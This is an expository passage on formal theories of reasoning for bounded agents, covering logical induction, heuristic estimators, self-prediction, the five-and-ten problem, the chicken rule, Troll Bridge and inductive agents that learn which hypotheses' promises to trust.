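Logical induction still tests the agent against a bookie, but limits what the bookie can compute. It also lets the agent lose some money, as long as no such bookie can win an unlimited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues define this condition using a market that opens once a day.

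A *deductive process* produces a growing list of proved statements. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent can read the list, but the interesting claims take a long time to appear on it.

Each day the agent posts a price between $0 and $1 for every claim. This price is the agent's probability for the claim. The agent must buy or sell tickets at that price with anyone who wants to trade, and each ticket pays $1 if the claim is true. In the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct, only finitely many prices differ from zero on any one day, so the agent can write down its whole state of belief.

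Most tickets have not paid out yet, so the market needs a way to value them. Garrabrant and colleagues use the day's "plausible worlds", which are all the assignments of "true" and "false" to the claims that agree with the theorems published so far and respect "and", "or" and "not". Early on, these include worlds where 1 + 1 is not 2. The deductive process removes such impossible worlds as it publishes proofs. In Lipman's theory the modeller has to infer the impossible worlds from the agent's choices, but here the list of theorems determines them.

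A *trader* is a program that decides how many tickets to buy or sell, given all the prices up to and including that day's. It has to be efficient, choosing its strategy for day n in a time polynomial in n. If Tᵢ is what the trader buys and sells on day i, including the cash it pays or receives, then W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) is the value in world W of everything it holds on day n. The trader *exploits* the market if the set of values

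{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n is any day and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In their shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, describe this roughly as earning unbounded profits with a finite tolerance for risk. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits.

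In one example, a market prices a ticket on "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, a single trader buys one a day, and the proof appears on day 4.

| Day | Spent so far | Gain in the worst plausible world | Gain in the best plausible world |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | $1.00 | −$1.00 | $1.00 |
| 3 | $1.50 | −$1.50 | $1.50 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 100 | $50.00 | $50.00 | $50.00 |

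On day 4 the worlds in which the claim is false are ruled out, so every ticket is worth $1. The trader never risked more than $1.50 and its winnings have no upper bound, so this market is not a logical inductor.

The market could have avoided this even if its price was wrong on day 1, as long as it corrected the price quickly enough afterwards. Suppose that from day 4 the price is 1 − 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n. The trader's purchases from then on never earn more than 12.5 cents in total. If the price is instead 1 − 1/n dollars, it also approaches $1, but those purchases earn about $12.56 by day one million, and their total earnings grow without limit. The criterion therefore rules out some markets whose prices eventually converge to the correct value.

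Traders can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the deductive process proves "A or B" but can never prove A or B individually. A trader who has bought ten tickets on A at 20 cents and ten on B at 30 cents has spent $5, and the tickets are now worth at least $10 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that if tickets had value only when a proof appeared, their prices would measure whether a claim is provable, and tickets on an unprovable claim and its unprovable denial would both be worthless. Because logical induction values tickets by plausible worlds, it can give such a claim and its denial positive probabilities that add up to 1.

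### Setting prices that no trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable market and prove that it satisfies the definition. The main step is to find prices at which a given trader has nothing to gain from trading.

Suppose the agent knows how many tickets the trader will buy or sell at each price. It can take a price, add the number of tickets bought or subtract the number sold, and then replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. A price that this adjustment leaves unchanged is safe, because the trader either makes no trade at that price or buys tickets for $1 each or sells them for nothing, and it can't gain from any of these. With many claims at once, the list of prices is a point in a many-dimensional cube, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous adjustment leaves at least one point of the cube unchanged.

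This is why demand has to be continuous in the prices. Consider a claim that is true exactly when its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that bought a ticket at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any price from 50 cents up would always win, and there would be no price at which it didn't trade. If its demand instead changes gradually from buying to selling, there must be a price at which it does nothing.

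The agent has to protect itself against infinitely many traders at once, and some of them trade badly. If the only trader were one that buys "1 + 1 = 3" at any price, it would push the price to $1 and keep it there. So the agent gives each simulated trader a budget. It scales down any trade that could push a trader's losses past its budget in some plausible world, and a trader that has used up its budget stops trading for good.

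An example with two traders shows how this moves prices towards the opinion of the trader with the better record. Each trader starts with $1, and they trade tickets on a series of similar claims. At price p, A demands 4 × (0.9 − p) tickets and B demands 2 × (0.3 − p), where a negative number means selling. The first claim's balancing price is 70 cents, at which A buys 0.8 tickets from B. The claim turns out false and A loses 56 cents. A can now risk only 44 cents on the second claim, so the balancing price falls to about 64 cents. If that claim is false too, A has nothing left, and the third claim opens at B's price of 30 cents.

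The full algorithm lists all the efficient traders, and the kth one starts trading on day k. The algorithm makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget, because a good trader may lose money before it profits. With a budget of $1, the buyer of "1 + 1 = 2" runs out of money after two days, before the proof arrives, but with $2 it can keep trading until then. The copy of trader k with budget b has a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, and the agent combines all the weighted trades into one trading firm.

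The weights ensure that the firm can lose at most $2 in total. If an efficient trader exploited the market, one of that trader's copies would win without limit while the firm's other copies together lost at most $2, so the firm would also win without limit. But on day n the agent sets prices at which the firm gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world, so the firm's total gain stays below $1. Therefore no efficient trader exploits the market.

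### What the traders force the agent to learn

Most theorems about logical inductors are proved by showing that a trader could exploit an agent that lacked some good property. For example, the price of each claim converges, because if a price swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, earning 20 cents each time.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems converge to $1 and refuted claims to $0. If two claims exclude each other, the limiting probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their limiting probabilities, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying the cheaper side of the equation and selling the more expensive one. A claim that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

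Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve. An agent could give every claim a probability of 0 until a proof appeared, then switch to 1, and it would end up certain of every theorem. A logical inductor also learns to give theorems high probability before their proofs appear. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, however long their proofs are. Then for any ε > 0, there is a day N such that on every later day n the agent gives φₙ a probability above 1 − ε.

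For example, a slow program might always print 0, 1 or 2, although nobody can prove this in general. Each claim "on input n, it prints 0, 1 or 2" can be proved by running the program on n, but that could take many billions of years. The agent still becomes confident of the nth claim by day n. Otherwise, a trader could keep buying tickets on these claims at a discount and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who would come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

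The result is different for digits that nobody can predict in time. Suppose the nth claim is that the digit of √2 in position 2ⁿ is a 1. Each claim is easy to write down, but the one for day 50 concerns a digit more than a quadrillion places along. If traders can't use any pattern to pick out a subset of these claims that is true more or less often than a tenth of the time, the agent's probability for the nth claim on day n approaches 0.1, because otherwise a trader could profit from the average error.

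This is the best justification so far for the 0.1 that Lipman's agent gives to each digit, but it depends on two conditions. The first is that the digits of √2 have no usable pattern, and nobody has proved even that a tenth of them are 1s. The second is that traders can't compute the digits in the time available. A trader can work out the nth digit in about n² steps, so on day n of a mature market the agent has to price that digit close to its true value.

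A good forecaster can also appear poorly calibrated when claims are unpredictable. Suppose a distant digit of π settles the first claim, another settles the next 10, another the next 100, and so on, with the claims in each group true if their digit is even and false if it is odd. An agent that can't predict these digits should give every claim a probability of about one half. But if all 100 claims in the third group are true, at least 90% of the claims so far are true, and if the next 1,000 are false, the proportion falls to at most 10%. For sequences like this, Garrabrant and colleagues prove only that the gap between the average probability and the proportion of true claims keeps returning to near zero.

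A logical inductor also gives reasonable probabilities on questions that no algorithm can settle in general, such as whether a program ever stops. It can't always become certain that a program runs forever. But given a list of programs that do, it learns to give almost no probability to the claim that the nth program will stop within f(n) steps, for any computable function f.

The last group of theorems concerns the agent's beliefs about its own future beliefs. Suppose it expects its probability for some claim to be either 0.9 or 0.5 in a month, with equal chance. Its probability today should then be the average, 0.7. Logical inductors learn to satisfy this condition, so they do not expect further thinking to move their beliefs in a particular direction. They also learn, roughly, that if they will later be more than 95% sure of a claim, the claim is at least 95% likely.

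Claims about the agent's own probabilities seem to pose a problem, because such a claim can refer to itself. An example is "the agent will give this claim a probability below 0.8 on day n". The claim is false if the agent is confident that it is true, and true if the agent is confident that it is false. A logical inductor's probabilities for such claims approach 0.8 so closely that no trader can tell which side of 0.8 they will fall on.

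### How long must the agent wait?

These properties hold only from some day N onward, and the theory gives no useful bound on N. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that it may take a very long time to reach. They also prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days. The definition therefore permits an agent that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 1 cent for the first billion days, as long as its prices after that are those of a logical inductor.

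The theorems describe how an agent's probabilities for whole families of claims must develop in the long run, but they do not exclude any probability for a particular digit on a particular day. This matters a great deal for Lipman's agent, which has one box in front of it and has to choose today. Like Hacking's theory, the criterion allows someone to be 99% sure of a digit for no reason, though it is much stricter than Hacking's theory about people who do this repeatedly.

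The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct gives every claim a definite probability every day. But the probability depends on arbitrary choices, such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders, and computing it would take far too long. The algorithm finds its prices by trying one list of prices after another and checking each list against every relevant combination of true and false claims. With only 100 claims, there are about 10³⁰ combinations and, even if the algorithm considered only whole-cent prices, about 10²⁰⁰ lists. Garrabrant and colleagues call the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". A stricter time limit for traders would make the algorithm faster but cause it to miss more patterns.

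Gaifman suggested in 1964 that an agent that has seen all the examples of a general law should become certain of the law. No computable procedure can do this and also be coherent in the limit. For the program that always prints 0, 1 or 2, a logical inductor eventually becomes certain that each output is 0, 1 or 2, but never quite certain that all of them are.

For an agent with limited computing resources, the most important omission in logical induction is a way to choose what to think about. The deductive process publishes theorems in its own order, and the algorithm works on every claim its traders mention, whether or not anything depends on it. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a good theory should account for the time and effort thinking takes, as Savage wanted, and that theirs does not. A logical inductor could estimate how likely a calculation is to change a decision, but choosing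 which calculation to run would still require another procedure, which starts the regress of decision procedures.

### Estimates from arguments

Mathematicians often form an opinion about a single conjecture without a long record of similar cases. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study one way they do this. The *presumption of independence* is the rule of treating two quantities as unrelated unless someone has an argument that they are related. Christiano and colleagues stress that the rule is not new, and Terence Tao had stated it in much the same form in 2012.

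An example is estimating the number of twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. About 1 in ln n numbers near n are prime, which is about one in 14 near a million. If "n is prime" and "n + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true about 1/(ln n)² of the time. But they aren't independent. If n is odd, so is n + 2, which doubles the estimate. Divisibility by 3 then lowers it, since one of n, n + 2 and n + 4 is always a multiple of 3.

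| Arguments taken into account | Estimated twin primes below 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6,247 pairs |
| Divisibility by 2 | 12,494 pairs |
| Divisibility by 2 and 3 | 9,370 pairs |
| Divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 | 8,785 pairs |
| Divisibility by every prime | 8,248 pairs |

The true number is 8,169, so the final estimate is off by about 1%. The same reasoning predicts that there are infinitely many twin primes, which nobody has proved.

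Unlike a proof, such an argument can lose its force when someone finds another one. Christiano and colleagues define a *heuristic estimator* as a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments and returns an estimate, which may change as people add arguments. They distinguish this from running experiments. Scattering points over a square gives an estimate of π without explaining why π has that value, whereas the twin prime estimate comes entirely from arguments.

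The table also shows the main danger: the argument about odd numbers is correct, but considering it alone makes the estimate worse. Someone who wanted a high estimate could present only that argument. Christiano and colleagues' main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the good uses of the presumption without also accepting spurious arguments.

The presumption can also mislead unintentionally. It suggests that the equation a³ + b³ = c³ has infinitely many solutions in positive whole numbers. Each time the range of a and b doubles, there are four times as many sums to try, and each is about a quarter as likely to be a cube, so the expected number of new solutions stays about the same. Euler showed in the eighteenth century that there are none. For fourth and higher powers, the expected number of new solutions shrinks with each doubling. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024)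 cites a heuristic argument of this general kind that Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam made for Fermat's last theorem in 1971, long before anyone proved it.

Later work has tried to specify what a good estimator must do. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* studies two conditions. Linearity requires the estimate for a sum to equal the sum of the estimates. Respect for proofs requires, for example, that an estimator give an estimate of at least 5 once it is given a proof that the quantity is at least 5. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If the arguments it already has imply that its estimates for some kind of quantity are 10% too low on average, it should have raised them. Logical inductors satisfy a similar condition, but only in the long run.

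*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* also discusses a *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that some heuristic argument adequately explains every mathematical fact. The missing cubes look like an extraordinary coincidence until one sees Euler's argument. Neyman proposed a more precise version of the principle in 2025 for reversible circuits, which scramble strings of 3n bits without losing information. Of the inputs that end in n zeros, about 2ⁿ should by chance produce an output that also ends in n zeros, or about a million when n = 20. Neyman conjectures that an efficient program can verify a short explanation for any circuit that has no such input, and that the same program would reject at least 99% of random circuits whatever explanation it was given.

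If somebody found a good heuristic estimator, it would suit Lipman's agent better than a logical inductor, because it could immediately give a probability for a single digit from whatever arguments the agent had. With no argument favouring any digit, the natural estimate is 0.1. But an estimator uses only the arguments it is given, so the agent would still have to decide which arguments to look for and how long to spend looking.

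## How can an agent choose when its own choice is something it must compute?

An agent may be unsure of mathematical facts about itself. If it runs a fixed program, what that program will do in front of Lipman's box is as settled as a digit of √2. An omniscient agent that knows its own program therefore knows what it will choose before it chooses. Omniscience, which was unrealistic but consistent in the earlier cases, can produce a contradiction here.

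Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, describe a simple case called the Simplified Adversarial Offer. In a version with envelopes, the agent chooses between a plain envelope, which holds 50 cents, and a tricky one, which holds $1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, picks the plain envelope, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the agent is omniscient and always takes the envelope it knows to be worth more. If its program picks the plain envelope, the agent knows the tricky one holds $1, so it picks the tricky one. If its program picks the tricky envelope, the agent knows it is empty, so it picks the plain one. Both cases are contradictory, so no such agent can exist.

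There is a difficulty even when nobody has rigged the options. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, consider an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill and cares only about money. A common way to value an option is to take the average payoff conditional on choosing it. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, then

P(gets $10 | takes the $10) = P(gets $10 and takes the $10) / P(takes the $10) = 0/0,

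which is undefined. Logic gives too many answers instead of none. In ordinary logic an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false, so "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true of an agent that takes the $5, and so is "if I take the $10, I get a million dollars".

The agent needs a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would happen if it did something that it will not in fact do. For an agent with a fixed program, this means asking what would follow if a mathematical fact were different. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) offers only partial attempts to make such claims precise.

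### Can someone deliberate and predict at the same time?

The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that a person cannot assign a probability to doing something while deciding whether to do it. This thesis is usually summarized as "deliberation crowds out prediction". If they are right, an omniscient agent that knows its own program can't deliberate at all.

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) criticises two of their arguments. One depends on measuring a person's probabilities by the bets she accepts. Suppose staying at home is worth $10 to her and going out is worth $5. Someone offers her a $12 ticket that pays $20 if she goes out. She should buy it and go out, because she ends up with $13 of value instead of $10. A 60-cent ticket that pays $1 if she goes out offers the same odds, but she should refuse it, because buying it and going out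 would be worth only $5.40. Whether she accepts a betting rate therefore depends on the stakes, so on this view she has no probability for going out.

The other argument is that such a probability would be useless. To compare going out with staying at home, she needs to know how good each would be, not how likely she is to choose it.

The betting argument is weak. It shows that a bet on one's own action changes the action, but the agent could already have had a probability for that action, just as water in a small cup has a temperature before a hot thermometer warms it. The argument from uselessness considers only the current choice. In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek suggests many other uses for these probabilities. For example, someone who has not quite decided whether to leave a party might think it 90% likely that she will stay, and warn the babysitter.

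Levi defended the thesis in his title, *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, against Rabinowicz. Vavova (2016) objects in *Deliberation and Prediction* that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis. There is something odd about using evidence of one's own habits while making up one's mind. A person who has abandoned ten diets has good evidence that she will abandon the eleventh, but if she treats this as settled, she is no longer deciding whether to keep to the diet.

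A formal agent needs less than Spohn and Levi claim. If it gives every option a probability above zero, it can at least calculate what to expect from each. The calculation is impossible only when the agent is certain what it will do, as a logically omniscient agent that knows its own program must be. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) proposes a weaker thesis, that nobody can always predict a free agent, even if they have full information about it and it never acts at random. Demski and Garrabrant's example fits this thesis. Their agent does the opposite of whatever prediction it hears, so nobody can tell it a correct one.

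### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that isn't omniscient can still choose the wrong bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that knows its own code and knows that it will receive whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement like "if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y". If it finds one in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If the program searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though the design looks safe.

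The explanation uses a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a system of arithmetic can prove that if a particular statement has a proof in the system, then the statement is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself. The system can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because one might expect the system to prove the conditional for every statement, which would express that its proofs are reliable.

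In the following argument, S is the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose that S has a proof.
2. The agent searches long enough to find that proof. Since $5 is more than nothing, its program takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
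5. Therefore, if S has a proof, S is true.
6. The agent's own system of arithmetic can prove line 5, because it can reason about the agent's code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove S.
7. The agent finds a proof of S and takes the $5.

Everything the agent has proved is true. It never takes the $10, so the statement "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true in the logician's sense. More thinking will not correct the mistake, since the agent has no false belief to find. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof *spurious*, since the $10 looks bad only because the agent does not take it.

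The same argument does not prove that the agent takes the $10, because the program takes the $5 when it finds a suitable proof and the $10 only by default. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) traces the problem to agents knowing the order in which they search for proofs. Without that knowledge, the agent could not infer from "there is a proof" that it will find that proof before a different one.

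A fairer program would look for any proof about what each bill leads to, starting with the shortest. It would take the $10 here, because the proof that the $10 bill pays $10 is very short. But if the payout rule were complicated, that proof would be longer while the spurious one would hardly grow, so the program could find the spurious one first.

Some people reply that a real machine is never certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. Demski and Garrabrant answer that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can reason the same way within that 95%. Uncertainty can also give the agent the wrong counterfactuals. For example, a robot that would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged robot does many foolish things. If it turns left only for this reason, its choice isn't based on anything about the road on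 the right.

### Taking any action you prove you won't take

Vladimir Nesov proposed a patch for proof-searching agents. Before the agent compares its options, it looks for a proof that it will not take a particular option. If it finds one, it takes that option immediately. People call this "playing chicken with the universe", or the chicken rule.

The chicken rule works because it prevents spurious proofs. Suppose the agent could prove that taking the $10 pays nothing. It can also prove, from the payout rule, that taking the $10 pays $10. Since it cannot get both payoffs, it could prove that it will not take the $10. The chicken rule would then make it take the $10, so a false statement would be provable in arithmetic. Therefore, if everything provable in arithmetic is true, the agent never finds the spurious proof, never has to use the rule, and takes the $10 for the right reason.

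Benson-Tilsen shows that agents of this type have no real alternative. He gives the agent an oracle that reports whether any given statement has a proof, and has it check possible payoffs for each option in a fixed order. If it first asks whether the $5 bill pays $5 and whether the $10 bill pays nothing, it takes the $5. If it first asks whether each bill pays the highest possible amount, it takes the $10. Starting with the highest payoff has much the same effect as the chicken rule, because any option the agent could prove it won't take would look as good as possible. Benson-Tilsen proves that this is the only order that guarantees the best choice whatever the options pay.

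He is not satisfied with the result. The agent protects itself by sabotaging its self-knowledge, and it isn't clear that it would keep the rule if it could rewrite its program. No computer can provide the oracle, either. And if arithmetic turns out to be unsound, an agent that proves it won't drink poison has to drink it under the rule.

### Probabilities and forced exploration

Oesterheld and colleagues report that having an agent maximise expected utility using a logical inductor's probabilities fails, for a reason that Garrabrant pointed out in 2017. The approach is an obvious one to try because a logical inductor can assign probabilities to the outcomes of taking the $10 without proving which would occur.

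The spurious proof problem can also arise in a logical inductor's market, with a price in place of the theorem. Traders in this market can make conditional bets. For example, a ticket on what the agent gets if it takes the $10 is refunded if the agent takes the $5. Suppose a trader with most of the market's money drives the price of these tickets down to nothing. The agent then expects nothing from the $10 and takes the $5, so everyone gets their money back. The trader can do the same the next day, and because it never loses money, the market never corrects it.

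The usual remedy is *forced exploration*, which makes the agent take every option some small fraction of the time. If the agent takes the $10 on one day in a hundred, the trader loses money on those days and the market's prices come to reflect what the $10 bill pays. The agent must not be able to foresee when it will explore, or the trader could bet accurately on exploration days and misleadingly on the others. The agent must also keep taking worse options occasionally forever, which could be disastrous if one of them is to drive off a cliff.

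Exploration also teaches an agent what happens when it takes an action rarely and at random, which can differ from what happens when it takes that action as a policy. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. An applicant who steals only on rare, random occasions may get away with it, because the interviewer can't foresee those thefts. If she concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes it her policy, the interviewer will notice and won't hire her.

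The same thing can happen with the two bills. Suppose that just before choosing, the agent gives a probability to taking the $5, and it receives a bonus of $100 times that probability. If it nearly always takes the $5, it gets about $105 a day. But the bonus is already fixed when it chooses, so whenever it explores and takes the $10, it gets $5 more than if it had taken the $5. It learns to take the $10 nearly always, and ends up with little more than $10 a day.

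### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule and forced exploration both make an agent take an action it does not consider best. Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents an example, found by Sam Eisenstat, that exploits this. An agent can cross a bridge and gain $10, or wade through a stream and gain nothing. A troll watches the bridge and blows it up if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which costs the agent $10.

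Suppose the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove and takes the option with the higher expected value, choosing the stream if they tie. It also follows a chicken rule, which makes it cross if it assigns probability zero to crossing. The troll counts crossing because of this rule as crossing for the dumb reason.

The agent can now reason about itself. Suppose there is a proof that crossing costs $10. The agent then values crossing at −$10 and the stream at $0, so it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Therefore, if there is a proof that crossing costs $10, crossing does cost $10. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. The agent becomes certain that the bridge will explode if it crosses, so it wades through the stream, although the troll would have let it cross for a good reason.

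The agent would refuse to cross the bridge even if an explosion cost only a ten-thousandth of a cent. It is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed, so it is not weighing a small risk against $10.

In a simpler version, the agent acts only on proofs, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. One reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, because to cross it would have to prove that crossing is safe. That amounts to proving that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do. Demski replied that people should not evaluate an action by assuming that they would have to be insane to take it. A chess player who did this could reject a good move just because it looked insane, when it looked insane only because she was going to reject it. His reply is persuasive for the agent with probabilities, which should be able to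 judge that its logic is probably consistent and risk crossing, but less so for an agent that can act only on proof.

Demski claims that a learning agent could stop crossing even after seeing many times that the bridge holds. In his example, an exploring agent with a logical inductor could cross safely for a long time, gaining $10 on each crossing, until it notices the proof and stops. He leaves out the details. *Passing troll bridge* calls the argument sketchy and reports that a variant of logical induction might get across, so the argument is less secure for learning agents than for the others.

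Demski describes the result as a catch-22, because the chicken rule protects the agent from spurious proofs but exposes it to Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he notes that an easy solution to Troll Bridge is to keep the agent's counterfactuals separate from its conditional beliefs. The agent can then be certain that it won't cross and still judge that crossing would be fine. This solution still requires an account of where the counterfactuals come from.

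### Learning which promises to trust

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the question by assigning no rewards to the options an agent doesn't take. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. In each round it sees a finite set of options, picks one and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It learns nothing about the other options. The agent tries to do well only in the present round.

The agent uses a list of *hypotheses* to choose. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A simple hypothesis might recommend the plain envelope every time and promise 50 cents. A hypothesis can also be a long program that analyzes the options before recommending one. In round t, the agent gives its own estimate of its reward, eₜ, and then receives the actual reward, rₜ. Oesterheld and colleagues call the agent a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

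The agent must not overestimate in the long run, meaning that the average of eₜ − rₜ over the first T rounds must not have a positive limit as T grows. This requirement is weak on its own, since an agent could meet it by always choosing badly and correctly expecting to do badly.

The agent must also have grounds for ignoring any hypothesis that keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate. To get those grounds it has to follow the hypothesis in some rounds, which count as tests. If the hypothesis promises hₜ in round t, its record is

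the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the rounds in which the agent tested it.

If a hypothesis outbids the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, its record must fall without limit as those rounds go by. A hypothesis that always keeps its promises has a record that never drops below zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often.

Together these conditions solve the envelope problem. One hypothesis recommends the plain envelope and promises 50 cents, which the agent receives whenever it tests the hypothesis. After some round, the agent's estimate is therefore always at least 50 cents. Since the agent can't overestimate in the long run, it must earn 50 cents on average. The tricky envelope is empty whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the plain one in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds. The same argument applies to the bills without any chicken rule, because the agent gets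 $10 every time it tests the hypothesis "Take the $10 and get $10."

The promises are necessary because rewards alone can mislead the agent. Suppose the agent can take one of two sums in each round, and one rule takes the larger sum while another takes the smaller. If the agent happens to test the first rule when the sums are 30 and 40 cents and the second when they are 60 and 90 cents, the better rule earns 40 cents and the worse one earns 60. But if each rule promises exactly what it will deliver, the better rule promises 90 cents in the second case, and the agent has no reason to doubt it.

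### An auction with two bidders

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such an agent can exist by constructing one that holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, which can be 1/(n × i²) for the i-th hypothesis in round n.

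The allowances shrink over time, but each hypothesis's total grows without limit, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does. A hypothesis that has failed before can therefore always accumulate enough money for another test. The total allowance per round, averaged over all rounds, tends to zero. This prevents the agent from overestimating in the long run, because hypotheses can overpay only as much as their allowances cover.

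In a short run with the envelopes, the list contains two hypotheses. The first, the modest one, recommends the plain envelope and promises 50 cents. The second, the boastful one, recommends the tricky envelope and promises 90 cents. Both start with no money, and the modest one wins the opening tie.

| Round | Modest bid | Boastful bid | Envelope taken | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0¢ | 0¢ | Plain | 50¢ |
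| 2 | 50¢ | 25¢ | Plain | 50¢ |
| 3 | 50¢ | 37.5¢ | Plain | 50¢ |
| 4 | 50¢ | 45.8¢ | Plain | 50¢ |
| 5 | 50¢ | 52.1¢ | Tricky | 0¢ |
| 6 | 50¢ | 5¢ | Plain | 50¢ |
| 34 | 50¢ | 50.1¢ | Tricky | 0¢ |
| 249 | 50¢ | 50.1¢ | Tricky | 0¢ |

The boastful hypothesis runs out of money in round 5 and must then accumulate its allowance until it can outbid its rival again. Each wait is about seven times as long as the one before. Over the first 1,000 rounds the agent earns $498.50, only $1.50 less than if it had always taken the plain envelope. These tests become rarer over time, whereas an agent that explores in a fixed percentage of rounds keeps losing money to exploration indefinitely.

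This agent needs slightly more computing power than each of its hypotheses. If each takes at most on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent can run in g(t) × q(t) steps, where q can grow as slowly as the designer likes. The agent stays within this limit by starting with a few hypotheses and gradually adding more.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that the agent needs the extra factor, unless it eventually expects the maximum reward in almost every round that offers a choice. If the agent ran within the hypotheses' limit, a hypothesis could simulate it, recommend an option the agent would not take, and promise the maximum reward. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it. An agent of this kind can therefore judge only hypotheses whose computational limit is a little tighter than its own.

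### Digits of π, predictors and games

This approach gives Savage's bettor some guidance. Suppose that in round t the agent can choose a sure sum or a ticket that pays $1 if the binary digit of π in position 2ᵗ is 1. One hypothesis recommends the sure sum, and the agent always receives the amount it promises. Another recommends the ticket and promises slightly less than 50 cents, say 49. If the agent cannot predict these digits better than chance, the ticket pays 50 cents on average in the tests, so this second hypothesis builds a good record.

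In the long run, the agent's estimate therefore can't stay below the sure sum or below 50 cents. To earn that much, the agent has to take the ticket when the sure sum is below 50 cents and refuse it when the sum is above. If the sure sums alternate between 40 and 60 cents, it earns 55 cents a round on average. It learns to price the ticket correctly without computing the digits or assigning them a probability. As with logical inductors, this depends on the unproved assumption that the digits have no pattern the agent could use.

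The theory also applies to *Newcomb's problem*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take only a closed box, or take both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. *Causal* decision theorists take both boxes, because their choice can't change what is already in the closed one. *Evidential* decision theorists take only the closed box, because people who do so usually find the $1 million in it.

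Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to take only the closed box. With rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agent receives the promised reward whenever it tests the claim "take the closed box and get $1 million". But this requires a predictor that can foresee the tests. If the predictor knows the agent's habits but not when the agent will try something new, the closed box may be empty in those rounds, and the guarantee no longer applies.

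This theory treats untaken options differently from a standard approach in machine learning, in which an agent tries to minimise *regret*, the gap between what it earned and what the best alternative would have earned. With the envelopes, an agent that always takes the plain one forgoes $1 every time, so its regret never falls. It can reduce its regret if it can randomise in a way the other side can't foresee. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require reducing regret, and they give an example where low regret is a bad goal. Suppose option A pays 75 cents to an agent that always picks A, and option B would have paid that agent $1. For an agent that always picks B, both options pay 25 cents. Always picking B therefore leaves an agent with no regret, but it earns only a third of what it would earn by always picking A.

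Their results on games are more surprising. Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma in every round. Each gets 60 cents if both cooperate and 20 cents if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $1 and the other gets nothing. A player can therefore guarantee itself at least 20 cents by defecting. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every outcome, or mixture of outcomes, that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself, some pair of their agents settles arbitrarily close to it. So two such agents can learn to cooperate nearly all the time, even though each cares only about the present round.

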